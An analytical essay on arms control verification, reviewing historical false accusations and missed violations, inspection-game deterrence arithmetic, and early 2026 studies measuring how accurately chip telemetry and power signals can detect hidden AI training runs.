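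In 1987 six US agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably cheated. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that President Reagan broke the tie in favour of the accusation. Hafemeister believes officials wanted to relieve pressure on the US to accept a Soviet proposal for a complete test ban. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) describes similar behaviour a decade earlier. Sykes sat on an Air Force panel whose majority concluded that the official formula overstated Soviet yields, and the Air Force never asked the panel to meet again.

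The dispute ended after each country let the other measure one of its tests from close to the explosion. President George H. W. Bush reversed the accusation in 1990, and the treaty was then ratified on 11 December that year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The main harm from the error was a delay in ratification. The Senate held back its consent partly because it doubted that the US could measure Soviet tests well enough. The two countries were due to exchange data about their test sites only after ratification, so the delay also held up data that could have improved the measurements if the US had a way to check them.

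### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using lethal chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said the US had physical evidence of poisons made by fungi. If he was right, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers toxins.

*The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reconstructs the case. Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, described aircraft releasing a sticky yellow liquid that made people vomit blood. Reports through the end of 1981 totaled 260 attacks in Laos and at least 6,500 deaths. Two American university laboratories found fungal toxins in some of the samples that refugees and others had handed over.

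Then, in January 1982, a British defence scientist put samples under a microscope and found they were mostly pollen. US officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the poison into victims' lungs. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them, and neighbouring spots on one leaf contained pollen from different plants. On a trip to Thailand in 1984, Meselson and two bee experts watched swarms cover an acre or more with yellow spots within minutes.

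The chemical evidence also weakened. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 samples from the alleged attacks and British scientists tested about 70, but neither found any toxins. Canadian scientists did find toxins in the blood of five out of 270 Thais who had never reported an attack, which suggested that some people might have been eating mouldy food. The interviews were weak evidence too, because American officials had asked leading questions and Hmong military leaders had chosen whom they could interview. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin reviewed 217 of the interviews and found that only five people had described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report.

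The accusation could still be true, since the toxins could have decayed during months of storage. Tucker considers it an open question whether anyone used toxin weapons in Laos and Cambodia. The US had not withdrawn its claim about those countries when he wrote, but Robert Gates conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearings for CIA director that the claim about Afghanistan was false.

The US lost credibility, which is hard to measure. Tucker thinks the Clinton administration repeated the mistake and did more tangible harm. On 20 August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials said was making nerve gas for Osama bin Laden. The only physical evidence they disclosed was one soil sample. No laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and nobody had tested control samples for pesticide residues or other contaminants.

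### An earthquake in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American satellites had just detected what looked like preparations for a test. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty less than a year before, and four days after the tremor the US sent it a formal protest saying that a nuclear explosion had probably taken place.

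The tremor was an earthquake under the sea, more than 100 km from the site. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains how analysts got it wrong. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compression waves and slower shear waves, and each second between their arrivals means about 8 km of distance. One station that the US used, in southern Finland, happened to be almost exactly as far from the earthquake as from the test site, so the gap matched the one from a Soviet test in 1990.

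Data from a second Finnish station showed that the tremor was at least 80 km from the site, but the analysts used only stations in the US monitoring system. The test ban treaty's prototype data centre drew on more stations. Van der Vink and colleagues write that if the analysts had followed a similar procedure, they would have known within hours that the tremor was offshore. The shape of the waves was another clue, because earthquakes usually make stronger shear waves than explosions.

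On 21 August the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal faxed the Pentagon that the tremor was at sea and at least 100 km from the site. A week later the *Washington Times* quoted Pentagon officials as having "high confidence" that a nuclear test had taken place. Sykes, who supported the test ban, suspects that officials leaked the outdated story to discredit it, but he could not prove their motive.

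Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. The Acronym Institute's *US Accepts 'Seismic Event' Was Not Russian Test* (1997) reports that on 4 November the CIA director announced that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, though his experts could not say whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. Opponents of the test ban cited the episode as evidence that nobody could verify the ban. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997) drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the technical systems had performed very well and the US agencies less well.

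The coincidence that alarmed the analysts was less remarkable than it seemed. Russia was probably preparing experiments that the treaty allows because they produce no nuclear explosion. Sykes counts five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya in 11 years, four of which Defense Department officials at first called suspicious or ambiguous. If the test site looked busy a quarter of the time, at least one of the five earthquakes would probably coincide with apparent preparations by chance. More sensitive instruments will detect more earthquakes and therefore more such coincidences. Seismometers recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada test site on the day of one American experiment of the same kind.

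### An empty tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 the US suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The evidence, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, was a huge amount of excavated soil, along with dams and a pipeline that could have supplied cooling water. Such a reactor would have broken a 1994 agreement between the two countries. The suspicion soon reached the press. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, who had handled North Korea at the State Department, blamed deliberate leaks by intelligence officials. He knew that the country put many kinds of facilities underground, so he urged the US to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

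North Korea asked for $300 million for access but later dropped the demand. In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site, measuring and filming every tunnel. They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the site did not violate the agreement "at present" (Acronym Institute, *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999). A second team found it unchanged and empty a year later (US State Department, *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility*, 2000).

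This false alarm never became a false finding, because the US raised its suspicion and waited for the inspection before drawing a conclusion. Whether the US paid for that access is disputed. NTI notes that North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection. The US insisted that it gave the food only on humanitarian grounds, but critics in Washington saw a link between the aid and the visit. Even $300 million would be a small loss compared with the collapse of a nuclear agreement. But paying for access sets a poor precedent, because it gives governments a reason to dig suspicious tunnels.

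### Iraq, first missed and then falsely accused

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections of its declared material while it ran a secret weapons programme. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, writes that inspectors discovered its extensive illegal activities basically only after the 1991 Gulf War gave them access.

In 2002 the US and British governments claimed that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own searchers found none either. One source of the claim was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. Ifft recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though inspectors could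 go anywhere and a Scud is hard to hide.

The earlier miss helps explain why inspections that found nothing persuaded so few officials. The discoveries of 1991 gave officials reason both to expect cheating and to distrust inspections. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding weapons that exist. An official who starts out 50% sure that Iraq has weapons should be only 9% sure after inspectors find nothing, but one who starts out 90% sure should still be 47% sure. If the second official also thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would find them only half the time, he should still be 82% sure.

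This false finding did far more harm than the others, because it helped start a war that killed many thousands of people. Governments relied on other intelligence and did not let the inspections finish, so the error was not the inspectors'. People still argue about how far leaders were themselves misled.

### Violations that came to light late

Tucker and Zilinskas point out in *Assessing U.S. Proposals to Strengthen the Biological Weapons* that the Biological Weapons Convention has had no formal monitoring system since it took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a massive weapons programme anyway. Outsiders learned of the programme's anthrax production through a leak that killed people living nearby, and of its full size from senior defectors. One of them, the programme's former deputy director Kenneth Alibek, came to the US in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

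Alibek doubted the yellow rain story. He said the Soviet Union had given up on toxins as weapons of war after 1973, because anthrax and smallpox could cover much larger areas. He did not know every part of the programme, but if he was right, the US was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of using a type of weapon it had abandoned while Soviet scientists worked on more dangerous ones.

Ifft adds that a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. An accident, defectors, dissidents and a war exposed these programmes, so the chance that a violation is exposed can be higher than the monitor's own chance of detecting it. But monitors can't control when a defector comes forward, and such discoveries often come too late.

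The US handled a third violation more slowly than it detected it. The INF Treaty's ban on medium-range land-based missiles outlasted its inspections, which ended in May 2001. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, set out what happened when the US came to suspect a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | US raises its concern with Russia in diplomatic meetings |
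| 2014 | US accuses Russia in public |
| Late 2016 | The treaty's commission holds its first formal meeting on the issue |
| Late 2017 | US names the missile |
| November 2018 | US explains publicly how Russia broke the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends after US withdrawal |

American analysts probably had suspicions before 2013, but the State Department's published timeline starts that year, so it doesn't show how long they waited. More than three years passed between the public accusation and the disclosure of the missile's name.

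The US believed that Russia had tested the missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and then put the same missile on trucks. The treaty allowed such tests only for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. The US showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never to Russia or the public, so Russia could say it did not know what it was supposed to correct. Podvig and Woolf think this secrecy made a settlement harder, though they doubt that either government could still have saved the treaty by the end.

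### Bad monitoring and bad faith

Some of these failures came from instruments and analysts, and others from what officials did with the results:

| Case | Error in monitoring or analysis | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 150-kiloton limit | Correction for geology too small | Kept it against the evidence and accused on a tied vote |
| Yellow rain | Poorly controlled samples and interviews | Announced a finding before laboratories confirmed it |
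| Kara Sea | Left out available stations | Leaked the claim after receiving a better analysis |
| Kumchang-ri | Could not tell what a tunnel was for | Leaked the suspicion, but inspected before making a finding |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Trusted an unreliable source | Went to war before inspectors had finished |
| 9M729 | None evident | Withheld the details for years |

Better sensors would have made little difference in the first and third cases, because the data needed to correct the error already existed. But nobody without a stake in the answer had to check it. Tucker draws a similar lesson from yellow rain and also proposes two standards of proof. A government could voice concern or ask for an inspection if a violation is more likely than not, but it should need something close to the proof required in a criminal trial before calling for sanctions.

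### Raising a question in private

Arms control treaties give governments a place to ask questions before they accuse each other. The US and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission for their 1972 agreements, and the INF Treaty, START and New START each had a similar body. Delegates meet in private and can exchange technical data. A government can test its suspicion with little harm to an innocent party, much as a bank can ask a customer for a code instead of refusing a payment.

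In 1973, American satellites spotted about 150 new Soviet silos that looked much like missile silos, including their blow-away doors. If they had held missiles, they would have raised the Soviet total about 9% above its limit. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres. The US accepted this in early 1977, after further talks and a review of its intelligence. The Heritage Foundation worried that the Soviets could still convert the silos, but it agreed that they were unlikely to risk hiding so many missiles where the US was bound to notice.

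The commission could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar by itself. The US raised the matter there in 1983 and made the accusation public in its 1984 compliance report. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. It let three members of Congress visit in 1987, but they doubted the claim, and Soviet delegates later conceded to the commission that the radar would do this poorly. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it. Podvig and Woolf attribute his decision to both a shared understanding of the facts and American warnings that the Senate might reject START if the radar stayed.

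Private talks can also leave a real violation unchallenged. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia keep hundreds of warheads that it would otherwise have lost. The probability of detection was effectively 100%, but the US chose not to object and never treated the change as a violation. A new type was supposed to look different, so the commission agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the missile's container.

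The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty separates suspicion from accusation more strictly. Its data centre publishes the time, place and size of each tremor, but it is not allowed to say whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it. Sykes reports that the US and some other countries insisted on this rule. The rule prevents the centre from making a false accusation but also from contradicting one, so in 1997 it had to leave the judgement to the same governments that were arguing about the tremor.

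### Inspections on demand

If an answer doesn't satisfy the country that asked, the chemical weapons and test ban treaties let it request an inspection. Their rules protect against frivolous requests in different ways:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a formal request for clarification | 10 days | 48 hours |
| If the council does not vote | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection takes place |
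| Votes needed | 31 of 41 members to stop it | 30 of 51 members to approve it |
| Possible penalties for an abusive request | Paying for the inspection | Paying for preparations; temporary loss of the right to request inspections or sit on the council |
| Status | In force since April 1997 | Never entered into force |

Under the chemical weapons rule, the council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote against it. Under the test ban rule, an inspection cannot go ahead if at least 22 members do not vote for it. The chemical weapons rule allows more needless inspections in order to miss fewer violations, and the test ban rule does the reverse.

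The penalties apply only to abuse, so a government that asked about a tremor in good faith and turned out to be wrong should face no penalty. But the council decides what counts as abuse, and a small country with a weak case might not ask for fear of being penalized.

No country is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. There have therefore been no needless challenge inspections in almost three decades, but the convention's strongest tool has also never been used against a suspected violator. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that countries tend not to invoke such inspections when the suspect is backed by a great power. Ifft blames the habit of treating a request as an accusation, and wants governments to see requests as an ordinary way to clear up ambiguities.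 That may be hard to achieve, because as long as nobody makes routine requests, the first one will look like an accusation regardless of the treaty's wording.

Delay can spoil the evidence too. Ifft cites the long wait for UN inspections after the first reports of chemical weapons use in Syria. Investigators of yellow rain never reached the alleged attack sites, because Laos and Vietnam refused them entry. The Chemical Weapons Convention now gives inspectors a right to enter such sites, take samples and interview witnesses, and Tucker thinks those powers would have made the dispute much easier to resolve.

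### Who does the inspecting

A neutral inspector might also make a finding more credible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They distinguish between countries that inspect each other, new organisations that a treaty creates, and existing organisations that take on the work.

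In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an organisation 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time. Organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. All ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, came from two-country treaties.

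The paper argues that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political, but its data show only which arrangements countries chose, not which made fewer errors. Governments can also ignore neutral inspectors, as some did over Iraq in 2003. A stronger argument may be that a neutral body gives more countries access to evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that many countries have no large intelligence services of their own and must rely on the treaty's organisation to tell them whether others comply.

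For a future AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove the political obstacle that has kept challenge inspections unused. But every false alarm would also trigger an inspection, unless another check came first.

### The arithmetic of a second test

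Take the earlier example of 1,000 sites with one violator, where the first test has 95% detection and 5% false alarms. The monitor then applies a second, independent test to the flagged sites, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, and makes a finding only if both tests are positive. The probabilities multiply:

detection: 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false findings: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of innocent sites

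| Procedure | Chance of catching the violator | Innocent sites found guilty | Chance that a finding is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 95% | 50 | 1.9% |
| Second test only | 90% | 10 | 8.3% |
| Both in sequence | 85.5% | 0.5 | 63% |

The second test cuts false findings a hundredfold, and the monitor has to apply it to only about 51 sites. But it also raises the probability of a miss from 5% to 14.5%. If the monitor runs both tests once a year, it will still make a false finding about every two years, which is a reason to hear the accused government's explanation first.

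The monitor can avoid some of the extra misses by continuing to watch a site more closely than the others even after it passes the second test. Yellow rain and the silos show that a question can stay open for years, with the accused neither found in violation nor cleared.

The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. For the 150-kiloton limit, the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that combining two independent seismic methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, narrows the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three narrows it to 1.5. An error in the geological correction that all the methods share would remain. In the example with 1,000 sites, suppose that a tenth of the first test's false alarms have a cause that always produces a false alarm in the second test too. The expected number of false findings then rises from 0.5 to 5.4, and the chance that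 a finding is correct falls from 63% to 14%.

Confirmation also takes time. In the earlier example of secret missile building, a monitor with a 20% chance of noticing each month had a 96% chance of noticing within the 14 months available. If a second test takes five months, the first alert must come within nine months, and the chance of that is 87%. The second test then confirms 90% of those cases, so the overall chance of a timely finding is 78%.

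Inspectors reached Kumchang-ri about five months after the December 1998 talks on the site, and their visit lasted three days. If a treaty settled the terms of access in advance and confirmation took one month instead of five, the chance of a timely finding would rise to 85%.

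## How high must the odds of being caught be to deter a state?

A government can study the monitoring system before it decides whether to cheat, so the base rate of violations depends on how good the monitor is. The examples so far have instead assumed that exactly one of the 1,000 sites breaks the rules, whatever the monitor's quality. If detection is likely enough and the penalty is large enough, no government will cheat. Every alarm would then be false, so a long record of false alarms could come from a useless monitor or from one that deters everybody.

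### The deterrence condition

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices. If the monitor catches it, it ends up worse off by L than if it had complied. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is worth zero, so cheating does not pay when

p > G / (G + L).

Avenhaus (2004) derives this condition in *Applications of Inspection Games*. It depends only on how the penalty compares with the gain:

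| Penalty compared with gain | Detection probability must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| A quarter as large | 80% |
| A ninth as large | 90% |

A mediocre detector can therefore deter a state that fears the penalty. A 90% chance of detection, which the IAEA once aimed for, would deter any state whose gain from cheating was less than nine times the penalty. At 20%, the lowest of the agency's current planning levels, the gain would have to be less than a quarter of the penalty.

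Each state has its own G and L, so no single detection probability is right for all of them. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) recall in *Inspection Games over Time* that IAEA administrators still wanted a single figure. The statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

Monitoring can also deter by making a violation less useful. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) considers both this effect and the probability of detection. If hidden missiles are worth half as much because their owner can't test them, G falls from 1 to 0.5. With a penalty of 4, the required detection probability falls from 20% to 11%.

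Officials have often objected that this kind of analysis assumes bad faith in states that have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that to show that compliance is a state's best choice, an analyst has to work out what the state would get from cheating.

### False alarms punish compliance

So far a state that complies has nothing to fear. Now suppose that the monitor wrongly flags an innocent state with probability a, and that the state suffers the same penalty L as a guilty one. Complying is then worth −aL instead of zero. Cheating does not pay when

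(1 − p) × G − p × L < −a × L,

which rearranges to

p > (G + aL) / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, a false-alarm rate of a = 5% raises the required detection probability from 20% to 24%. False alarms don't change the expected payoff from cheating at a given detection probability, but a government that may be penalized even if it complies has less reason to comply.

Another way to write the condition is

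p > a + (1 − a) × G / (G + L).

The detection probability p must therefore exceed the false alarm probability a, however harsh the punishment. A monitor that flagged guilty and innocent states equally often would deter nobody. Without false alarms, a government could make up for a weak detector by threatening a severe punishment.

Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm costs the state less than a real violation does, because an investigation can clear it. If that cost is F, the condition becomes p > (G + aF) / (G + L). These are the required detection probabilities when G = 1 and L = 4:

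| False alarm probability | Innocent state suffers the full penalty (F = 4) | Innocent state suffers a quarter of it (F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 20.2% |
| 5% | 24% | 21% |
| 20% | 36% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% |

False alarms do little to weaken deterrence if the monitor resolves them before anyone imposes a penalty, which is another reason to ask a state about an alarm before making a finding. The detection and false alarm probabilities must also cover the same period. The monthly tests described earlier have a 46% chance of producing a false alarm over a year. If a false alarm brought the full penalty, the yearly detection probability would have to exceed 57% to deter a state.

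### When inspectors cannot check everything

Inspectors rarely have the staff to check everything, and the party they inspect knows it. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, treat it as an ordinary statistical test extended to cases where the inspected party chooses its actions with the test in mind.

Avenhaus uses fare dodging as a simple example. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60, and checking a passenger costs the transport company €1.50. Checking everyone would stop the dodging but lose money, while with no checks nobody would pay. The stable outcome is a mixed strategy, in which each side acts partly at random. The company checks 5% of passengers, so the average fine per dodged trip equals the fare, and 2.5% of passengers dodge, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

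Doubling the fine would halve both figures. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the city was checking about as often as the model recommends, and suspected that regular dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. Card fraudsters also face small penalties and try many times, so payment firms can tolerate a steady rate of cheating. An arms control treaty, however, may have to stop a state from trying even once.

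Dresher (1962) studied the arms control version at RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer series of events. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version. The state can see each inspection happen, and an inspection catches only a violation under way at the time.

Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in three months, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating, G. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/3 if the inspection is still unused, and otherwise in the third. A state that cheats in the first month gains G three times in four and loses G one time in four, for an average profit of half of G. Waiting for the inspection and cheating afterwards is no more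 profitable, because half the time the inspection comes in the last month and leaves the state no time to cheat.

A state is much harder to deter if it can count the inspectors' visits. Suppose inspectors have three visits in twelve months and the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, G. If the state cannot see the visits and the inspectors choose the months at random, they have a 25% chance of catching a violation, which is above the 20% needed to deter it. If the state can see the visits, it can wait until the inspectors have used them up, so even against their best plan it makes an average net gain of 22% of G by cheating. Any treaty with an annual quota of visits has this weakness for violations that leave no trace.

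When a violation leaves traces, as many do, deterrence depends on how long the state benefits before inspectors find it. In a model that Avenhaus developed with Morton Canty, the state's gain grows steadily until detection, and a full inspection at the end of the year always reveals the violation. With no other inspection, the penalty must exceed the whole year's gain to deter the state. Adding one perfectly reliable inspection that the state can see, halfway through the year, limits an undetected violation to six months, so the penalty need only exceed half the year's gain. If the inspector instead picks the date at random and the state cannot see the inspection, the average time to detection falls to about 4.4 months, and a penalty of 37% of the year's gain is enough.

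A less reliable inspection should come earlier. If a visible inspection misses half of violations, the best time for it is four months into the year, and the penalty must exceed 67% of the year's gain.

### Announcing the strategy first

If a state is certain to comply, checking it can only produce false alarms, so the inspector would rather not check. But if the inspector stops checking, the state has an incentive to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the stable outcome again involves some cheating. Suppose the inspector values catching a violation ten times as much as avoiding a false alarm, and the detection probability is 90%. The state then cheats about 0.6% of the time if the false alarm probability is 5%, and about 2.2% of the time if it is 20%.

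The cost rule from the first section leads to the same problem. When the threat of detection has made violations rare, most alarms are false. An inspector who judges each alarm on its merits will therefore tend to dismiss it, and a state that expects this can cheat safely.

An inspector can reduce cheating by committing to a strategy in advance, as Maschler (1966) showed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. The inspector can announce how often it will inspect without revealing the dates, but a state that has promised to comply can hardly announce that it will cheat. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used anyway, the state complies for as long as the inspector has inspections left. Without the commitment, the state would sometimes cheat during that time.

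If the evidence is noisy, the inspector can also announce its alarm threshold. The best threshold usually allows some false alarms. When measurements of a compliant state follow a bell curve, the inspector can rule out false alarms only by never raising an alarm, and then the state will cheat. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) proves that the best threshold makes detection just likely enough to deter. A lower threshold would add false alarms, which hurt both sides, without preventing any more cheating.

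How high that is depends on the penalty and on the quality of the evidence. Suppose a violation shifts the monitor's measurement by 1.5 or 3 sigma, and a false alarm brings the full penalty. The lowest false alarm probabilities that deter are:

| Penalty compared with gain | Violation shifts measurement by 1.5 sigma | Violation shifts measurement by 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as large | 1% | 0.006% |
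| Equal | 8% | 0.14% |
| A quarter as large | 36% | 1.6% |

With the weaker evidence and a small penalty, the monitor would have to accuse more than a third of innocent states to deter violations, and no treaty would survive that. Doubling the size of the signal reduces the share of innocent states accused to 1.6%.

In a model where the gain from cheating grows with time, Avenhaus and Krieger find that a state may be deterred only if the false alarm rate is within a certain range. Below that range the monitor misses too much cheating, and above it complying is nearly as bad for the state as cheating. If the gain is large enough, no false alarm rate deters the state. They also note that nobody has yet used the method in practice, because the inspector would need to know both sides' gains and losses.

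For monitoring that continues indefinitely, Avenhaus and Okada propose measuring errors by two average waiting times, the time until a false alarm if the state complies and the time until an alarm if it cheats. A treaty's members may find these figures easier to judge than the percentage chance of an error in each test.

### "After detection, what?"

All of these results depend on the assumption that a state caught cheating will be penalized. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US arms control agency, thought the penalty was the weak point of arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the argument a few months later in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

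Iklé distinguished responses that restore the military balance from responses that punish. If the injured country only restores the balance, a violator that is caught is no worse off than if it had complied. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, L is then zero, so the required detection probability is 100%. Even a 95% chance of detection would leave the violator with an average profit of 5% of G.

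This is a gap in the American standard of effective verification, which calls for a response that denies the violator the benefit. Such a response protects the injured country but gives the violator little reason not to try. The violator does lose something, such as the money wasted on weapons that no longer give an advantage, so L is rarely exactly zero.

Punishment burdens the country that imposes it. Iklé wanted the injured country to be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. But he expected governments to hesitate, because other policies might matter more to them than answering a past evasion. He also expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget.

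Let s be the chance that punishment follows detection, and suppose that a violator who escapes punishment keeps the full gain. The state then complies only if

p × s > G / (G + L).

If the penalty is four times the gain, the chance of being both detected and punished must exceed 20% to deter a state. If the state thinks that one in four detected violations is punished, the detection probability must exceed 80%. If it thinks only one in five is punished, even certain detection does not deter it. Better monitoring would have added nothing in the case of Russia's Topol-M missile, for example, because the US chose not to object. If exposure ends the benefit of a violation even when no punishment follows, the required detection probability at a one in four chance of punishment falls from 80% to 50%.

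In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, the defence analyst Brad Roberts (2001) wrote that treaties with many members had made punishment harder to organise in one respect, because a violation may threaten only a few members. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's.

Roberts also describes how false accusations can weaken later punishment. After the yellow rain affair, many American allies concluded that they could not trust the US to get its evidence right, which made it harder to build a coalition against the next suspect. A false finding therefore lowers s for every state that might cheat later, as well as punishing an innocent one. He adds that some allies probably find it easier to argue about evidence than to join sanctions, so the damage from past errors is hard to separate from reluctance to impose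 sanctions.

Forty years of practice had also produced some reasons for optimism. Iklé wrote before most treaties had their own commissions and inspectorates, and before the UN Security Council took on a large role in enforcement. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. Still, the chance of punishment can change much faster than the chance of detection because, as SIPRI observed, détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight, while engineers keep the solution to a technical problem once they have it.

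### Very large gains and mistaken leaders

Some violations would benefit a state so much that no realistic penalty could offset the gain. If the gain is 99 times the penalty, the detection probability must exceed 99%. A government might value a secret weapon this highly if it believed its survival depended on the weapon, or if it expected a decisive lead in AI. A successful violation can also reduce the penalty, because other countries will be more cautious about punishing a state that has just acquired a powerful weapon.

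Reducing the violator's gain may be more practical than buying better detectors. If early detection could stop the project when the gain was only four times the penalty, the required probability of being caught would fall from 99% to 80%. That is still high, and the violation would have to be detected before the violator had secured most of the benefit.

Finally, leaders act on their own estimate of the odds of being caught. Suppose the penalty is four times the gain, G, and the true detection probability is 40%. A state that cheated would lose an average of G. But a leader who thought the probability was 10% would expect to gain half of G, and would cheat. With this penalty, any probability above 20% would deter a leader who estimated it correctly. If leaders may underestimate the odds by half, the monitor needs a probability above 40%.

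Showing other governments what a monitor can do would correct some of these mistakes, but it would also help them evade it. The US kept its evidence about the 9M729 missile from Russia, and a state can't take account of a capability it doesn't know about. Secrecy can also encourage compliance, since a state may comply because it overestimates the monitor. I wouldn't rely on that for long, because a state that got away with one violation would learn that the monitor was weaker than it had thought.

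Leaders also judge the penalty by its effect on themselves. Sanctions may impoverish a country while its rulers stay comfortable and in power, so L can be far smaller for them than it looks to outsiders. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and a treaty's members cannot choose which kind of violator they will face.

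## How accurate are the methods proposed for monitoring AI development?

Deterrence depends on how likely a monitor is to detect violations and how likely it is to raise false alarms. Researchers have only recently begun to measure these probabilities for AI, and most of the figures date from 2026. The figures come from laboratory tests, simulations and public records, and none of the tests involved a government that was trying to cheat.

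### Telling training from other work

Most proposed treaties would restrict training, in which a developer builds a model by adjusting its parameters, but would allow inference, in which a finished model answers users. The same chips do both, so a monitor at a declared data centre has to distinguish training from inference, preferably without seeing the model or its data.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs of about 160 tasks on nine chip models, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier, a vote among 400 decision trees, labelled each 30-second window as training or not.

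In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other tasks, and sorted them into training, inference and non-AI work. Kimpson, who trained a monitor only on permitted work, used the same kind of probe and chip.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used power meter readings for a whole data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls rhythmically. Their detector looks for a rhythm that persists even if its tempo drifts. They simulated the power data because measurements from real data centres are proprietary.

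| Study | Sensor | Detection probability | False alarm probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | 98.9% | 3.06% | 30-second window |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | Included in the 97% | Five-second recording |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | At least 99.9% | 0.6% during text generation, 0.1% when idle | Five-second window |
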